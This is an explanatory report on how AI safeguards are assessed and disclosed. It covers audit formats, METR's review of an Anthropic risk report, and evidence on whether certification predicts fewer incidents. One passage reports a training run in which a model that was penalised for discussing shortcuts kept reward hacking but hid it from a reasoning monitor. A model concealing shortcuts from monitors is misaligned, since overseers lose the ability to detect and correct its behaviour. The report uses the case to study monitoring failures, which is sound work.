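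Illinois's hosting service removed access late for 6% of sampled leavers and got a qualified opinion, while QuesTek did so for 50% and got a clean one. These samples are too small to show that QuesTek was worse. If both were random samples from large groups, the true rates could be from 7% to 93% for QuesTek and from 1% to 20% for Illinois. Illinois also had other failures, and different accountants judged the two suppliers. But the comparison shows that buyers shouldn't rank suppliers by accountants' opinions alone.

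The listed tests also let readers judge how much weight to give a result of "no exceptions noted". Insight Assurance inspected every recorded incident to see whether QuesTek had prioritised them by severity, which is fairly thorough. It inspected a network diagram to confirm that QuesTek tests software separately from its live system, but a diagram is mainly evidence of the network's intended design. For reviews of code changes, Insight Assurance used "a sample" without stating its size.

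The opinion also assumes that QuesTek's customers, and the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, operate certain controls of their own, which Insight Assurance didn't evaluate. If a supplier's report assumes that customers delete their former employees' accounts and a customer forgets to, the supplier's clean opinion doesn't protect that customer. Deloitte (2025) suggests that customers ask whether they have put these controls in place, whether they need separate reports on the supplier's own providers, and whether the accountant tested the repairs. QuesTek's management wrote that it had hired a new contractor to fix vulnerabilities on time, but the accountant gave no opinion on that response.

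### Certificates and assessment reports

A certificate contains much less than a SOC 2 report. It normally names the organisation, standard, scope, certification body and dates, but leaves out the tests and any minor nonconformities. If QuesTek had received a certificate instead, its customers might never have heard about the 962 late repairs.

An assessment report in NIST's style gives a result and an explanation for each determination statement, but usually no overall opinion. A responsible official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

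| Document | Overall judgement | Detail about failures | Main danger for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An opinion | Tests and exceptions for each control | Stopping at the opinion |
| Certificate | Conformity with a standard | Usually none | Assuming there were no failures |
| NIST-style assessment report | Usually none | A result for each statement | Losing a serious failure among many results |

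For AI safeguards, the best format is probably a short conclusion followed by a NIST-style list of results. Busy readers can learn from the conclusion what the assessor considers serious, while more careful readers can check that judgment against the list and disagree with it.

### What to put in a report and whom to show it

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report on a frontier AI company to give the audit's scope (including anything the auditors left out and why), the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. They also want detailed documentation where confidentiality allows. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

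AIUC proposes useful additions to the conclusions of assessments for financial firms that use AI. The conclusion should identify the configuration and conditions of use examined, the remaining risks, any conditions for approval, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that would require a new assessment. AIUC also says the firm, not the assessor, should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC sells assessments and so benefits from demand for them, but naming an accountable person takes little effort and makes it harder to blame the auditor later.

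A company must then decide how much to publish. Homewood and colleagues describe four options for reviews of compliance with a safety framework:

| What the company discloses | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Staff and managers may be more open with reviewers | Outsiders get no assurance |
| That a review took place, perhaps with the overall result | Low security risk | Little assurance and little pressure to fix problems |
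| A summary report | Outsiders learn the main findings | Readers may suspect that the company left out the bad ones |
| A detailed report with planned repairs | Strong pressure to comply | Companies resist it, and redactions may look self-serving |

Technology companies usually choose the second option for security audits, advertising the certificate and showing the report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. A company can also publish a summary and share detailed results privately with key stakeholders, which is the most comprehensive approach that Homewood and colleagues suggest. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public summary would come with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair, and an arbitrator or standard-setting body would settle disputes about redactions.

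Some secrecy is justified. If South's report included instructions for using the emergency account before South had closed it, a dishonest employee could follow them. A company can withhold the details of a gap until it has repaired it. But the number of critical failures, the sample sizes, the dates and the exclusions rarely help an attacker much, and they are most of what an outsider needs to judge the result.

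Illinois has reached a similar compromise. The full 2022 report on the hosting service, which the Illinois Office of the Auditor General addressed to the state's Auditor General, is on the legislature's website. In 2025, however, Auditor General Frank Mautino no longer distributed the full reports directly. He deferred to the department, which argued that publishing them would endanger its systems, but his office still published the opinion and figures such as "two of 34" (Mautino, 2025). The weakness of this arrangement is that the department, which has an obvious interest in hiding its own failures, decides what is too sensitive to release.

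### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

A published review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how these choices work in practice. METR examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The section resembles a small safety case. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't replace its entry-level researchers was not close to automating AI research, and that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields.

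METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each major claim separately. Three of the five grades show why this is useful:

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Quality of the reasoning | Adequacy of the information | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
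| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of such a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. A single grade would have hidden one of these two findings. METR agreed partly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. That evidence appeared after the model's release, so it can't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time.

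Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. On the crucial question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Even without confidential information, a reader can see that 16 such answers are compatible with a probability of 1% or of 49%, and only 1% is close to "very low". METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%.

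Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Since it followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, any revised answers could only make the model look safer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one respondent's missing answer as a "no". Because METR expected Anthropic to correct this, it also wrote an updated review without the objection. It published both, so readers can see what the outside check changed.

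Readers can't examine everything METR saw, because Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document with the survey questions, an internal review, and some results from monitoring the pace of its AI research. METR tried to indicate where this material affected its conclusions, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the material confidential. Anthropic had been more open about redactions in March, when METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on sabotage risks with access to the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version.

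Anthropic could also have vetoed the review of the February report. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. Even so, a veto makes published reviews less representative. If reviewers wrote equal numbers of critical and favourable reviews, and companies vetoed half of the critical ones and none of the favourable ones, twice as many favourable reviews as critical ones would be published. METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them.

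METR's review was also narrow. It didn't cover the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its conclusions don't extend to more capable models such as Claude Mythos Preview. There is no standing arrangement for outside review of every new report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust with authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August report had not done so.

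### One page on North and South

A one-page report on the two fictional developers could look like this. The weights are 5, 3 and 1, and the intervals come from the sampling methods described earlier.

| As of December 1 | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two of eight AI systems, which produce 90% of the answers customers receive | The chat service and the store for model weights |
| Compliance count | 90 of 100 declared | 90 of 100 verified |
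| Critical failures, of 10 controls | None in the 3 checked; 7 unchecked | 6, including two-person approval for exports and the pathogen filter |
| Weighted score | 95% declared; about 80% estimated after the recheck | 79% |
| Share of statuses determined by an outsider | 30% | 100% |
| Sampling result | 24 of 30 declared passes upheld; 59 to 81 of the 90 are plausibly met (95% interval) | 1 of 60 exports lacked two approvals; the true rate could be up to 7.7% (95% confidence) |
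| Pathogen filter | Blocked 190 of 200 harmful answers on March 10; 150 of 200 by calculation since the June threshold change | Blocked 15 of 50 in July |
| Dates of other evidence | Recheck in November | Records from January to June; tests in July |
| Untested risks | The research version without safeguards; whether every service uses the filter | Messages between its two agents; changes since July |
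| New assessment needed if | The main model, filter or threshold changes | The same, or South repairs a critical control |

A customer that wants to store its own confidential model with one of the developers has enough information to refuse South for now, because one person can copy weights through South's emergency account. The table doesn't justify choosing North instead, because North's two-person approval is among the seven unchecked critical controls and the evidence for it is a questionnaire answer. The customer should ask North for a test of this control with a dummy file before uploading anything.

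For a customer worried about pathogens, South's filter is plainly inadequate. North's looks better, but the testers used different answers for the two filters, and nobody has tested North's at its current threshold. Retesting both filters on the same answers would settle the comparison. A shop that wants a chatbot to track parcels may care about neither problem. It should ask which of the other critical controls protect its customers' data.

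The weighted scores are too close to rank the companies. North's is an estimated 80% and South's is 79%, and North's figure is much less certain. North is probably ahead on critical controls. Given the recheck, it is unlikely to have more than five failures among its ten, and South has six. But South's customers know which six controls fail and can plan around them, for example by keeping their own models elsewhere, while North's customers don't know which of its seven unchecked controls would fail, if any.

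Either company could soon change the comparison. South could repair its six critical controls and have the assessor confirm the repairs. North could have an auditor check its seven remaining critical controls, fewer than a quarter as many as the November recheck covered.

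## Whether better-assured controls are followed by fewer failures

If an auditor checks North's seven remaining critical controls, customers will know more about North. They will also hope that a good result is followed by fewer failures. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts the outcome that people use it to judge. Researchers have studied it for website certificates, workplace inspections and ordinary security controls, with mixed results.

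### Prediction and causation

Certified companies can have fewer failures than others even if certification prevents none. Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 4% chance of a serious breach in a year, and 500 careless ones each have a 16% chance. Suppose also that certification has no effect on security, but 400 of the careful companies are certified and only 100 of the careless ones are. On average, 6.4% of the certified companies will have a breach that year, compared with 13.6% of the others.

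The gap comes entirely from selection, meaning that the companies with certificates were different to begin with. Selection can also make a certificate look harmful. Careless companies may be more eager to get certified, because they need to look careful. If 400 careless companies and only 100 careful ones got certified, the certified group would have the higher breach rate.

A bank choosing a supplier only needs to predict which suppliers are less likely to have breaches, so a certificate that careful companies tend to hold is useful to it. A government deciding whether to make the certificate compulsory needs evidence that certification prevents breaches. In this example, compulsory certification would prevent none, and the certificate would no longer help the bank choose because every supplier would have one.

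### A certificate that attracted the wrong websites

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with the best-known trust seal were less trustworthy than websites without it. The study covered about half a million popular sites and used test results from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

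| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the left side was 0.17% and the right side 0.38%, so a site with the seal was more likely to be untrustworthy than a site without it. Economists call this adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, so a bad site risked little by applying.

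BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, and its members did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If its members had been no different from other sites, three or fewer would have been bad about 7% of the time by chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman estimates that BBBOnLine members did worse, though that difference isn't statistically significant either. The study is therefore much better evidence that a lax certificate can attract bad applicants than that a strict one keeps them out.

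The size of the TRUSTe effect is also uncertain. On TRUSTe's full list of 1,554 sites in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy, which is closer to the rate for uncertified sites. SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified and still had a worse group than average if its applicants were bad enough at the start.

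TRUSTe's early members seem to have been more trustworthy than later ones. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, and the untrustworthy share then rose fairly steadily. Edelman argues that good early members give a seal its reputation, which bad sites then exploit until users notice. New AI certificates could follow the same pattern, since their first holders are often large companies with reputations to protect.

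### Random inspections of workplaces

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect are more dangerous than average. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected workplaces with others can give highly inaccurate results, even after statistical adjustments.

California's safety regulator also inspected some workplaces at random, which avoids the problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to a US House committee, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers detected no harm to employment, sales or the firms'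 survival.

This is strong evidence that inspections can reduce harm. But a government regulator carried out these inspections, and the study can't separate the effect of finding hazards from the effect of fearing a penalty. As with the Gujarat pollution audits, the effect could be smaller for AI audits, which usually aren't backed by a regulator.

### Security controls and attacks

Companies often add security controls after an attack, which can make the controls look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using an official Israeli survey from 2020 and 2021. They analysed 993 companies that knew of a government guide to cyber defence. Each company reported which of 20 controls it used and whether it had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

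After the researchers adjusted for company size, industry and internet use, each extra control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an attack. They then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the number of controls and is assumed to affect attacks only through that number. Their instrument was whether a company said it had fully implemented the guide, which the government had issued in June 2017, well before the attacks in the survey.

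Their estimates imply that companies that had implemented the guide used 1.24 more controls than similar companies and were 5.8 percentage points less likely to report an attack. If the extra controls explain the whole difference, the effect of one control is:

−5.8 points / 1.24 controls ≈ −4.7 points per control

The estimate has changed sign but is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about ten points fewer to one point more. For the companies most at risk, having all six of the most basic controls, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 80% to 42%, though that estimate is also imprecise.

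The assumption behind the method is doubtful. A company that implements a 140-page guide probably also runs its controls more carefully, and the calculation credits all of that care to the number of controls. The raw attack rates show how much the number leaves out:

| | Fully implemented the guide | Did so partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

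Companies with the same six controls differed by 18 points. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to companies that hadn't implemented the guide being more likely to have added the controls after an attack. The same pattern would appear if companies that had implemented the guide operated their controls better. In that case, how well controls operate matters a great deal, and counting them doesn't measure it, but the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

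The survey also counted failed attacks, and only about a tenth of the affected companies reported any harm. Companies with good monitoring notice more attempts, which would make their controls look less useful than they are.

Evidence about security certificates is thinner. *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) examined 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, and 76 certifications to ISO/IEC 27001. Share prices tended to rise after Cyber Essentials awards and fall after ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. These changes show how investors reacted, but not whether the companies had fewer breaches. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian grid operators that found ISO/IEC 27001 had mixed effects on technical security.

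According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. Selection could explain much of this difference. Comparing the certificate's two levels would be more useful. DSIT, the British department responsible for the scheme, describes the basic level as a verified self-assessment and the Plus level as the same five areas of control with independent testing added. If similar organisations made fewer claims at the Plus level, that would be some evidence that testing helps.

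### What insurers' data can show

Insurers and brokers have records that researchers usually lack, showing what each client said about its controls and whether it later made a claim. They also sell insurance and security advice, so they benefit when clients believe their rankings.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* comes from a large insurance broker and consultancy. Its analysts matched clients' self-assessments with a year of claims and notices of possible claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, they calculated a "signal strength":

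signal strength = P(claim or notice | control absent) / P(claim or notice | control present)

The highest ratio was 5.58, for tools that automatically enforce secure settings. But 96% of clients said they had these tools, so the result depends on the few that didn't. Among 1,000 clients, for example, 40 would lack them. If four of those 40 and 17 of the other 960 had a claim, the ratio would be about 5.6. If only two of the 40 had a claim, it would be 2.8. The analysts also considered each control in isolation, and a company that lacks such common tools may be careless in other ways.

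Two of the three questions about multi-factor authentication had ratios of about 0.85, meaning that clients with the control had slightly more claims. Marsh McLennan interprets such a ratio as no discernible effect, but ratios above one as evidence that a control works. Clients that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a ratio of 1.44. This is consistent with partial coverage leaving gaps, but these clients may also have been more careful in general.

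Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks awareness training and phishing tests fourth among the controls associated with fewer claims. In a phishing test, a company sends its staff fake versions of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of training with more than 19,500 employees of a health-care organisation. But training those who clicked on a fake email lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, and how recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

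The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they measure different things, insurance claims and clicks. But the simplest explanation for the difference is that companies that train their staff also do other things well. In that case, knowing whether a company trains its staff could help an insurer predict claims, even if the training does little to prevent them.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of many controls. Limiting what attackers can reach from outside and installing security updates quickly consistently came out best. Outsiders can partly observe both controls without relying on a questionnaire, which may be one reason they predict outcomes well. Woods and Seymour disclose that they both had ties to the cyber insurer Coalition.

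### Why AI is harder to study

None of these studies measured AI controls against later AI incidents, and such a study would face at least three difficulties.

Serious incidents are few and hard to compare. Suppose 5% of AI systems with good assurance scores and 10% of those with bad scores have an incident in a year. Researchers would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, but there are only a dozen or so frontier developers. Adding incidents from ordinary businesses would combine events as different as a mistaken refund and the theft of model weights.

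Reporting is uneven, and good monitoring increases the number of reports. If a developer has 10 incidents and notices 8, while a competitor has 20 and notices 6, the safer developer will seem to have the worse record. Public databases would add another distortion because journalists write more about famous companies.

AI systems also change quickly. If researchers count incidents for a year after an assessment, but the developer replaces its model after three months, any incidents in the last nine months will come from a system that nobody assessed. The assessment might then seem to predict nothing, even if it was accurate.

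### When a measure improves and the behaviour doesn't

A company's results can improve because its test became easier. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, some fake emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others about 30%. A company that used a convincing email in January and a clumsy one in June could report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing.

People or systems can also learn to satisfy the measure itself. In October 2026, Google described an example involving reward hacking, where a model gets a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can monitor that text for signs of shortcuts. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

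Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. It also reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have raised far fewer alerts as the behaviour got worse. An auditor who confirmed that the monitor ran without interruption could still miss the problem.

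Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts, although the run was small and not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

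Companies face a similar pressure when contracts depend on a score. The remedy is to keep at least one measure out of both training and payment decisions, and to check it against the behaviour itself. Google noticed the problem because it had examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could follow many similar systems, such as 2,000 customer-service agents, to test whether verified or weighted scores predict AI incidents better than compliance counts do. An insurer like AIUC would be a good partner because it sees both test results and claims, but outsiders should do the analysis because AIUC sells the certificates.

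Every company would first declare its status on the same list of controls. Assessors would then check the controls of 1,000 agents chosen at random, and check the other 1,000 a year later. The study would run as follows:

1. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the researchers publish their definition of an incident, their severity weights and their method of analysis.
2. For each agent in the first group, they record the declared count, the declared weighted score, the verified count and the verified weighted score.
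3. For a year, reviewers who don't know the scores read a random sample of conversations from all 2,000 agents and look for incidents. They also record claims, changes to each agent and repairs.
4. The researchers compare how well each of the four measures predicted incidents in the first group, after allowing for how many conversations each agent had and which tools it could use.

Having the same reviewers look for incidents at every company avoids penalising those with good monitoring. Recording all four measures for the same agents also removes selection bias, because companies don't choose whether to be in the verified group.

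One way to compare the measures is to take every pair of agents in which one had an incident and the other didn't, and calculate how often the agent with the incident had the lower score. A useless measure would get 50%. If the declared count got 55% and the verified count 65%, verification would improve prediction. If the verified weighted score also got 65%, the weights would not help predict incidents in general, though they might still help predict severe ones.

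Verification can look like a poor predictor of incidents when it leads to repairs. If assessors find six broken critical controls and the company fixes them within a week, a low score will be followed by a year with few incidents. The researchers should therefore update each score after repairs.

Because the order is random, the study could also test whether the checks reduce incidents. If the agents checked at the start had fewer incidents during the year than those still waiting, the checks and the repairs that followed probably prevented some, as the inspections in California did. The comparison would need to include every agent in each group, even those whose companies ignored the assessors' findings.

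Even with 2,000 agents, the study would probably find no case of usable pathogen instructions or stolen model weights, so it could show only how well the measures predict common failures. Developers would still have to rely on direct tests of their safeguards against the rarest and worst failures.
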